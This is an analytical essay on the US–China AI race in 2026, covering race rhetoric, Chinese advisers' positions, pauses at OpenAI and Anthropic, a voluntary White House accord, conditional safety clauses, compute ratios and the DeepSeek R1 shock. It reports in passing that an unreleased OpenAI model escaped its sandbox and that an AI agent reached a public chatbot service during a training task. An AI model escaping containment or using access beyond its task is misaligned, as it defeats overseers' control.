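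Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, raises two further objections. He sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese state. That seems unfair to Amodei, whose passage on China covers both possibilities. Bauschard's more serious objection is that an overwhelming American lead might convince Beijing that it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Governments that were falling behind sometimes took such steps in the *Intelligence Rising* games, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a hostile laggard gambles if it still has a chance of winning.

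### Washington's case against a slowdown

Trump treats second place in the AI race as worth almost nothing. Bessent and House Speaker Johnson take a similar view, which Johnson used to argue against a moratorium. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that Trump also dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "sick conspiracy".

Anthropic rejects this view in its May paper, arguing that the word "race" falsely implies a finishing line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing struggle for advantage instead. But it also argues that an advantage in compute compounds over time and that the chance to secure a lasting lead may soon pass, so officials who accept its argument have almost as much reason to hurry as those who believe there is a finishing line.

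Trump's conduct doesn't fit well with the idea of a single prize. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported in September that, besides loosening the limits on Nvidia's H200 chips, his administration had held back from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies that had systematically distilled American models. China supplies rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for precision-guided missiles and drones, and under a truce between the two governments it kept supplying them in return for lower tariffs. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

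A president who expected the loser to get nothing would probably not help his rival for the sake of a trade truce. Trump could defend the chip sales on other grounds, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, but he seems to weigh AI against other interests much as leaders do with most foreign policy questions. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told NDTV that senior policymakers on both sides have to do this. The enmity behind American policy, as the race models use the term, may be lower than the speeches suggest.

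### Development first, in Beijing's version

Gao Wen, a national adviser, called development "paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that he also opposed restrictions that hold AI back because of "one concern or another". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

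Gao and Gong both want some rules. According to Free Press Journal, Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong called for compulsory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation. In his second essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and for companies to report serious incidents publicly. So the two sides disagree about slowing all frontier development but worry about some of the same systems. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, said a company may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, which is a problem for both sides.

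Chinese state media were more hostile. The Global Times, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI, shut the country out of global AI governance and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to withhold chips from China and keep it as far behind as possible. A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt that the slowdown was meant to benefit both countries. But dominance can't be the whole motive, because the proposal begins with American companies, and Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

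The Chinese speakers said little about needing to catch up with America. Gao argued for speed because China needs development, and he thought cooperation would make AI advance faster while conflict would hurt both countries. His argument differs from Trump's and would still apply if the United States stopped. But Gao and Gong are advisers who don't decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its next model, and those companies may have their own reasons to hurry.

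### Two American companies slow down

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment in which developers test it). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, describes a pause in September that covered the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, to make time for safety and security work. The two accounts may describe separate pauses or one long one.

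OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but does not say how long the pause lasted or estimate that cost. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites TechCrunch, which linked the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service while working on a training task.

A shortage of compute may have made it easier to pause training, because a company that pauses can use some of the chips to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because it needed the capacity for existing ones. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

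Anthropic announced its delay on the same day as OpenAI's statement. It had put off pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, for its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) gives the details from Amodei's second essay:

- the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January;
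- dozens of engineers who had been improving the models' capabilities have moved to safety, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 other employees are following them;
- Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, so that thieves would find it harder to steal them, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses;
- smaller research projects continue, and will make up for part of the lost time.

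Amodei said Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of safety than the company could yet meet. He stressed that no safety incident had caused the delay.

Chinese developers announced nothing comparable. They may have paused privately, since Chinese companies publish less about safety, and the Anthropic delay became public only because Amodei chose to write about it. But the advisers in Hong Kong clearly saw no reason to slow down, and a Chinese official had recently said that China's computing capacity had more than doubled in a year.

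The American pauses show that a developer can put safety ahead of speed while its foreign rival carries on. It is harder to say how much speed the two companies gave up. Six weeks is well inside the lead of "at least several months" that Anthropic estimated in its May paper, so even on Amodei's reasoning the delay was short enough to keep the lead. Outsiders also have few means of checking what happened. OpenAI has published a record of how well its models predict text, partly to give the industry a common measure of progress. InfoCom points out that nobody else can repeat the tests behind these figures, because they use OpenAI's private code, and that the company's chief scientist admits such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's and would be better placed to confirm a delay.

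Some critics suspect commercial motives. Karpf notes that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two quarters running and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would have helped it stay ahead. This is a good reason for somebody other than Anthropic to decide the pace, which is Karpf's main point. Commercial motives explain Anthropic's own delay less well, because a leader that delays alone gives its competitors time to catch up.

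### An accord without penalties

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the controls work. An independent auditor would assess them, and a board committee would ensure that the company fixed any problems. According to IANS, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

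Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) explains that the accord contains no penalties and doesn't state who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. The accord's text allows that Congress might one day make the steps law.

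The accord may improve safety, and Amodei welcomed its similarity to his own proposal for outside evaluators. But it does not limit how fast companies develop AI. It mostly formalises measures that a careful company would want anyway, and there is no penalty for ignoring it.

It also fits poorly with the theory that a lead gives a country room to regulate. Anthropic had warned that governments would avoid regulating AI if China caught up. In September 2026 the United States was ahead, according to both Trump and Anthropic, but the government still preferred voluntary promises and cited China as a reason for pressing on. A two-year lead might have changed this, but the missile gap showed that politicians can invoke a rival that is far behind almost as easily as one that is close.

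### What became of the hotline

A few days before the accord, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Afterwards the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a new system for notifying each other of AI incidents, which Amodei calls a hotline. The dialogue revives official talks on AI that they first held in 2024.

Little seems to have come of it so far. Within days, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down appeals for cooperation despite the progress at the summit. In December the status of both arrangements was unclear. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng don't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI when Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen in November, according to the Free Press Journal. Gong said the two countries still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they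 must report.

Even a working hotline would provide only part of what the models of pacing require. Each government would learn about the other's accidents but not how far the other had advanced, so the observation lag would remain. News of accidents could still help if it persuaded leaders that the danger was real and shared. But if American officials learned mainly that Chinese systems kept failing, they might become more determined to win the race, as in Tan's model, where each side trusts its own precautions more than its rival's.

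### Safety rules that depend on what others do

Leading developers have written policies on which safeguards they need before they train or release a dangerous model. Some of these policies let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

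Under a similar provision in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and said it would press the American government to regulate. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead.

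Neither of the 2025 clauses distinguished between foreign and domestic competitors, so an American company could invoke its clause in response to a release by DeepSeek or by another American company. Chinese releases are likely triggers because many are open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed by anyone who downloads them. Anthropic's May paper also cites a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than American models did. But the model would also have to be capable enough to count as dangerous under the American company's policy.

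The case for these clauses depends on the kind of danger. If a freely available model already gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, a second model with the same knowledge adds little, and a company that holds it back loses customers for a small gain in safety. With loss of control, each poorly controlled system is another chance of disaster, whatever other developers have released, so a competitor's carelessness is no reason to be careless too. A clause that covers both dangers can therefore permit too much. It could also start a chain in which one company relaxes its rules because of a Chinese model and another then relaxes its own, citing the first.

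In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted against the logic of these clauses. OpenAI tightened its precautions while complaining that it didn't know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and Anthropic delayed a model without waiting for others to do the same. The clauses allow a company to relax its rules but don't oblige it to, and a company may feel pressure to use them only when a competitor is about to overtake it.

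### Does talk of a race block regulation?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that fear of a foreign rival leads governments to give up safety rules, which leaves every country less safe. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and thinks its promised benefits are false. He argues that deregulation can't secure a lasting lead because AI capabilities spread too quickly, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He also argues that deregulation doesn't necessarily speed up innovation, since clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that it harms national security by making it easier for enemies to obtain tools for propaganda and biological weapons. He thinks the belief in deregulation survives because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and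 politicians prefer simple stories.

There is good evidence that American companies use the argument in this way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of users. The scandal had nothing to do with China, but he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen later called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told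 Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that anything connected with China gets done.

These cases show that companies find the argument useful, but not that it caused any particular bill to fail. Trump prefers light regulation in general, and Congress might not have passed an AI safety law even if it had never heard of DeepSeek.

The Chinese half of the argument has less support. China already regulates recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and in May 2026 the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive AI law. Rivalry with America hasn't prevented any of this. Gao opposes restrictions that would hold development back, but his reasons are mainly domestic. So deregulation doesn't look very mutual, at least for AI already on the market. Neither country legally limits how fast its developers may advance.

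The best reply to Abiri is that a country's rules bind only its own developers. If American rules caused a long delay, the most capable models might come from companies that test less, and everyone would be worse off. Abiri's point about shrinking leads strengthens this reply, because a country only a few months ahead can lose its lead through a short delay. But the objection applies to slow or expensive rules, not to a duty to report incidents, which takes almost no time. The blogger thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China.

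Rivalry can also be an argument for regulation. OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't lose out to careless ones, and Amodei wants a federal law because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to reach every developer. No law binds every country, so between countries the same worry about being undercut becomes a reason to have no rules.

### Which decisions trace back to China

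Export controls are the clearest case of a response to a rival's programme, because without a Chinese programme there would be nothing to restrict. But trade talks and a scandal also strongly influenced when Washington loosened or tightened them. The effect on American military spending on AI is less clear. Transformer reports that the Defense Department's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after officials and defence companies had warned about China for years. But AI also became much more useful in those years, so the department would probably have wanted more of it anyway.

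China is plausibly part of why Washington refused a slowdown. Trump and Johnson gave it as their main reason, and a slowdown would have been easier to defend without China as a rival. But Washington might have refused anyway. Trump wants large investments in data centres and dislikes regulation. He also called the safety warnings a conspiracy, which suggests that he saw little danger that would justify slowing down.

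China's AI programme explains how far Anthropic is willing to slow down, but not why it wants to. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. The last two would still apply if China had no AI industry. His change of position between May and September also came from accidents and faster progress in American laboratories, and Anthropic had published its paper on China before the change.

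Rivalry between American firms better explains the ordinary pressure on developers. Altman told his staff in September that he might try to coordinate a pause with rival laboratories, and OpenAI complained in its November statement that it didn't know what "other labs" were doing. It didn't say where those laboratories are, but it probably meant American ones, because if Chinese models are several months behind, OpenAI could pause for six weeks and stay ahead of them, while Anthropic could overtake it in that time. Amodei concedes that his own company, Anthropic, adds to the pressure. He writes that its example of good practice has more influence when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

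Foreign and domestic competition partly overlap. NDTV reports that Chinese models, often far cheaper, threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI. That gives an American company a commercial reason to keep improving, even if its managers never think about national security. A Chinese developer could create this pressure while remaining months behind.

American restrictions seem to have affected China more than American models have. NDTV notes that Beijing has avoided the H200 chips Trump was willing to sell in order to build up its own industry, and the Global Times treats the call for a slowdown as one more barrier. Chinese developers would want to improve their models in any case, because they compete with each other and the government wants growth. But American policy has given them a reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the country that is withholding the chips.

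## How much room the leading country has to slow down

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Anthropic estimates a similar lead of several months or more, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees it as time that American developers can use for precautions. Which view is right depends on how much of its lead a developer loses by giving up chips, and whether Chinese developers could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

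### Months between models

Nobody can know how long China will need to reach America's present level, so researchers usually measure how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is today. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the first the forward-looking gap and the second the backward-looking gap. The two gaps are equal if both countries keep improving at the same pace. If American progress speeds up and Chinese progress doesn't, China will need longer to catch up than the backward-looking gap suggests.

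Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For every day since 2023, it takes the score of the best Chinese model and counts how long ago the best American model last scored about the same or less. By this measure, China has trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

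Government testers disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones. In July 2026, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The American testing centre CAISI found that the gap was widening. According to The Decoder, CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about as good as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

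Estimates of how far China lags may differ partly because they use different tests. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He told the Hindustan Times (*China is having another AI moment*) that Chinese developers seem to tailor their models to the tests, possibly without meaning to.

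The leading country's apparent lead also depends on when it is measured, because companies release models only every few months. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released newer models.

Epoch AI also dates models by their public release, so it misses those that companies haven't released. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for this, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to rush theirs out.

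At the low end, Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a gap of two to three months. Some comparisons make the two countries look closer still because they don't measure time. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 per cent, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. These scores have no natural zero, so the percentage difference between them means little. A difference of 39 points means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, which doesn't show how many months of work separate the models.

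Six to nine months is a reasonable range for the American lead over China in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and reports that the lag may grow to nine as Chinese companies lose access to chips and to American models.

### Sixteen to one, or nine to one?

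The American lead in compute looks much larger, but estimates of it count different things. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the leading Chinese ones, including compute that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has 9 times as much as China.

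80,000 Hours describes the 16 to 1 estimate as a ratio between countries, but ChinaTalk's account of the same estimate shows that it compares laboratories. National totals also include chips whose owners don't build frontier models. If the laboratory and national estimates are both right, frontier laboratories' share of national compute is about 1.8 times as large in the United States as in China.

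The ratio is even larger for production. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but China uses far more than it makes. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese compute. Some of these chips never enter China. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth.

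A count of chips also doesn't measure how efficiently each side uses them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for the comparable o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. But in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI doubts that laboratories with few chips find better methods faster than their richer rivals, which can run more experiments and pay researchers more.

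China's models can come close to America's despite the gap in compute because export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains. A Chinese company may find enough chips to train one strong model but not enough to run many experiments or serve many customers.

### What giving up chips would cost

The Institute for Progress estimates that having 16 times the compute should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three and a quarter months. The institute thinks distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, or two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to Chinese laboratories having four times as many chips. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch AI observes.

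By this calculation, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would eventually lose about half their lead. They could lose more. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years, in which case halving their compute would set them back about four to seven months and might erase their whole lead.

Parrack's figures seem to leave more room to slow down. He estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers can't do all their work in parallel.

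Since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, research speed seems to grow roughly with the square root of compute. This inference is based on a single pair of numbers, so the table also shows results if extra compute helps less or more. The Chinese laboratory's research speed is set to 1, and the American laboratory's speed is the ratio of American to Chinese research compute, raised to the power shown.

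| Cut in the American laboratory's research compute | Compute compared with the Chinese laboratory | Speed, power 0.3 | Speed, power 0.5 | Speed, power 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.875 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

An American laboratory that halved its research compute would still be about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory. It could cut its compute by 71 per cent before its speed fell to the Chinese laboratory's, whichever of the three exponents relating compute to speed is right. After a 90 per cent cut, it would lose about 0.4 months of its lead every month, so a seven-month lead would last about 17 months. With the other two exponents, the lead would last about 26 or 13 months.

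The last row also roughly describes a proposal in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal would require companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. If the Chinese laboratory used half of its compute for research, the American one would have 0.35 times as much research compute. The group assumes that the safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The American laboratory's speed would then be about 0.84, and a seven-month lead would last more than three years.

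However, Parrack's estimate doesn't fit the past very well. If American laboratories had worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones since 2023, their lead would have grown by almost a month every month, but it has stayed between 4 and 14 months. Progress may be harder at the frontier, or Chinese laboratories may be getting help from the American ones. If they are getting help, the table understates their present speed, but they would lose some of that speed if the Americans slowed down.

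### Would the followers slow down too?

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. American companies now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Distillation gives Chinese companies some of the results much more cheaply. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

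ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting" because followers gain from more than distillation. They can buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price, and they know which methods have worked. Copying can also determine what a company works on. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

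If American developers stopped improving their models, the Institute for Progress's figures suggest that Chinese developers would catch up in 6.5 to 13 months. The shorter time assumes that they keep all the benefits of following a leader, and the longer one assumes that they immediately lose the benefit of distillation. In practice, they could keep distilling existing American models until they caught up, so that benefit would fade gradually. After that, they would have to advance on their own with far less compute.

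Delaying releases would reduce the American lead less than slowing research would. Suppose that learning from American releases saves Chinese laboratories six months, and that American laboratories hold each new model for an extra six months. In ChinaTalk's example, Chinese laboratories then get new models to learn from about six months later, and the real gap, which includes unreleased models, may hardly change. The gap between released models would shrink at first, so the delay might seem to reduce the lead more than it did. But research inside American laboratories wouldn't slow, and any danger from their unreleased models would remain.

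The essay *America First* suggests that the United States could slow down alone if Chinese progress depends on American releases, but admits that this is speculation without much evidence. How much Chinese developers depend on American models is uncertain. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the major gains in ability. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the distillation campaigns Anthropic exposed had very mixed effects.

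Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that China's lag could almost double without distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can close the gap but is unlikely to put a company ahead. He has less reason than an American competitor to exaggerate China's dependence. Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves a laboratory several times its compute, but probably not ten times. Together, these views suggest that an American slowdown would slow China somewhat, but by less than a month for each month of American delay.

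American companies are now trying to end distillation. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China, because Chinese laboratories would already be working without data from American models.

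### How the lead could disappear

All these calculations assume that China can't steal an American model. Parrack concedes that the lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that American laboratories are not on track to keep out a determined state. A theft could wipe out the lead immediately, and a developer that had cut its research compute would take longer to rebuild it.

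Racing doesn't solve the problem of model theft, because it gives the thief a better model to steal. The AI Futures Project argues that where security is weak, staying longer at lower levels of capability can be an advantage. A slowdown also gives companies time to improve their security, but only helps if they use it to do so.

Export controls could fail too. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese laboratories would gain about three months if they doubled their compute, and would erase the American lead if they quadrupled it. The US government has often loosened the controls, and a long slowdown would give Chinese chipmakers more time to catch up. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quoted by Fortune (2025), considers a lead of more than a year or two unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls. American developers who waited for a much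 larger lead before slowing down might therefore never get one.

For now, the controls seem to be working. Mint reports that Tencent's president has admitted that training of its models will slow, although the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips. If Chinese laboratories depend on rented and smuggled compute as much as the country does on average, losing all of it would extend the American lead by nearly three months. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is less sure about what happens after that. These estimates therefore support a temporary slowdown better than an indefinite one.

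China might also pool its compute. The AI Futures Project points out that the relevant measure is the compute in a single project, and that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States. The group's analysis put American compute at five times China's, Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent. At that ratio, China's total share could have been at most about 17 per cent, slightly more than Google's.

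If China pooled all its chips in a single project, an American laboratory could have much less room to slow down than in Parrack's calculation. If the United States had nine times China's compute and the laboratory had a fifth of the American total, its compute advantage over the Chinese project would be 1.8 to 1 instead of 3.5 to 1. If the laboratory then halved its research compute, and the Chinese project used its chips as the smaller rival does in Parrack's calculation, the laboratory would be about 5 per cent slower than the Chinese project.

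But pooling would force Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to give up chips they use to serve customers. Beijing might also struggle to take control of chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. If Washington noticed the pooling, it could lift its limits or pool American chips as well. This reply depends on Washington noticing soon after the pooling begins, and on American companies and officials being able to cooperate quickly.

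AI-driven research is the hardest of these dangers to quantify. If AI did most of the research, a month might bring as much progress as a year does now. A country that reached this stage six months before its rival could turn that short lead into a very large one. If the leading country slowed down just before this stage, its rival might reach it first and gain that lead instead.

A country with more compute would have an advantage in such a race because it could run more AI researchers. Epoch AI expects this to widen the American lead within a few years, even if the ratio of compute stays the same. That gives the United States some protection if it slows down, but makes theft and pooling more dangerous. The Asia Society replies that competitors can copy any advance and that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but four years would be a very long lag if AI progress became that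 fast.

The leading country's room to slow down depends partly on how the slowdown is designed. The AI Futures Project has suggested letting companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. If China is about seven months behind on released models, and American companies hold their models back for two months before release, this rule would give American and Chinese researchers AI assistants of about the same strength. The Americans would still have more chips to run them on. A longer wait would begin to give the Chinese better assistants.

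### Can the United States afford it?

Parrack concludes that the United States has room to slow down. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount in total, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for other uses, including defence. Even if three American laboratories each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would still be 15. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

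Parrack adds that going slower might not take longer overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. That is true only if a slower pace would have prevented those setbacks.

A month's delay does use up some of the lead, as Sacks's "every month counts" implies. Anthropic's six-week delay equals a sixth to a quarter of the lead he described, if China loses no time. But he doesn't explain why a five-month lead would be much worse than a six-month one. As 80,000 Hours points out, he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which is hard to reconcile with such a tight race.

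Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du make a more careful case against a slowdown in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), published by the University of Technology Sydney. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind. They instead recommend narrower cooperation that would need neither trust nor a slower pace, such as containing AI-caused cyber incidents before they spread through shared software.

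Zhang and Du's argument doesn't depend on the size of the lead, so it can't show that the United States would lose first place through a limited slowdown, though they may be right about what the two governments are willing to do. A country with nine times its rival's compute also has less to lose from slowing down alone than a country that is level with its rival.

In the example from which Gan took a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project supposes that strict limits on risk could reduce that figure to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. These numbers are illustrative guesses, and even the lower risk is very high. If they are even roughly right, the American lead gives enough time to make AI development much safer, but not enough to make it safe without China's cooperation.

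## How reports of a rival's projects change the race

American developers can use a six-to-nine-month lead to take extra precautions only if they and their government believe the lead exists. In January 2025, a single Chinese release convinced many Americans that their lead was disappearing.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), the company claimed to have trained it for $5.6 million on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Comparable Western models had needed far more money and compute.

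The $5.6 million figure was genuine, but DeepSeek had published it in December 2024 for V3, the model it later trained further to make R1. It was the cost of one training run of about eight weeks, which the company calculated by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said openly that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek also had access to more chips than the headlines implied. Its parent firm, High-Flyer, was one of several Chinese firms that stockpiled tens of thousands of Nvidia's A100 chips before American restrictions began. Even so, R1 probably needed far less compute than OpenAI's comparable model.

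Share prices fell on 27 January, a week after the release and a month after the cost figure came out. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* puts the loss in American technology shares at $1 trillion, with Nvidia down 17 per cent in a day. Attention to DeepSeek had grown over the weekend. Its app had become the most popular free app in Apple's store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*.

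Investors sold because R1 seemed to undermine the assumption that better AI needs ever more computing power, according to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*. Channels Television (2025) reported that the shock spread to energy companies. If investors had kept this view, news of a rival's success would have slowed the construction of American data centres. But politicians and technology leaders took the same news as a reason to hurry. Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call.

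### New decisions and old plans

Late on 27 January Sam Altman praised R1 and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the clearest public statement by an American developer that a Chinese model changed its schedule. He didn't name the releases, but BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled.

The table separates what R1 caused from what people had already planned.

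| Event in early 2025 | Earlier plan | Part that R1 played |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January: Trump revokes President Biden's order on AI | He promised this in his 2024 campaign | None |
| 21 January: OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project | They had prepared it before R1 came out | None |
| 27 January: investors sell Nvidia shares | None | Main cause |
| 31 January: OpenAI releases o3-mini, a small version of o3 | On 17 January Altman promised it in about two weeks | Little or none |
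| 31 January: Texas bans DeepSeek's app from government devices | None | Main cause |

When Altman promised o3-mini on 17 January, he also thanked the outside researchers who had tested it for safety. R1 appeared three days later, so it can't have shortened that testing. OpenAI may have released other products earlier than planned, but that doesn't by itself mean faster research or weaker testing.

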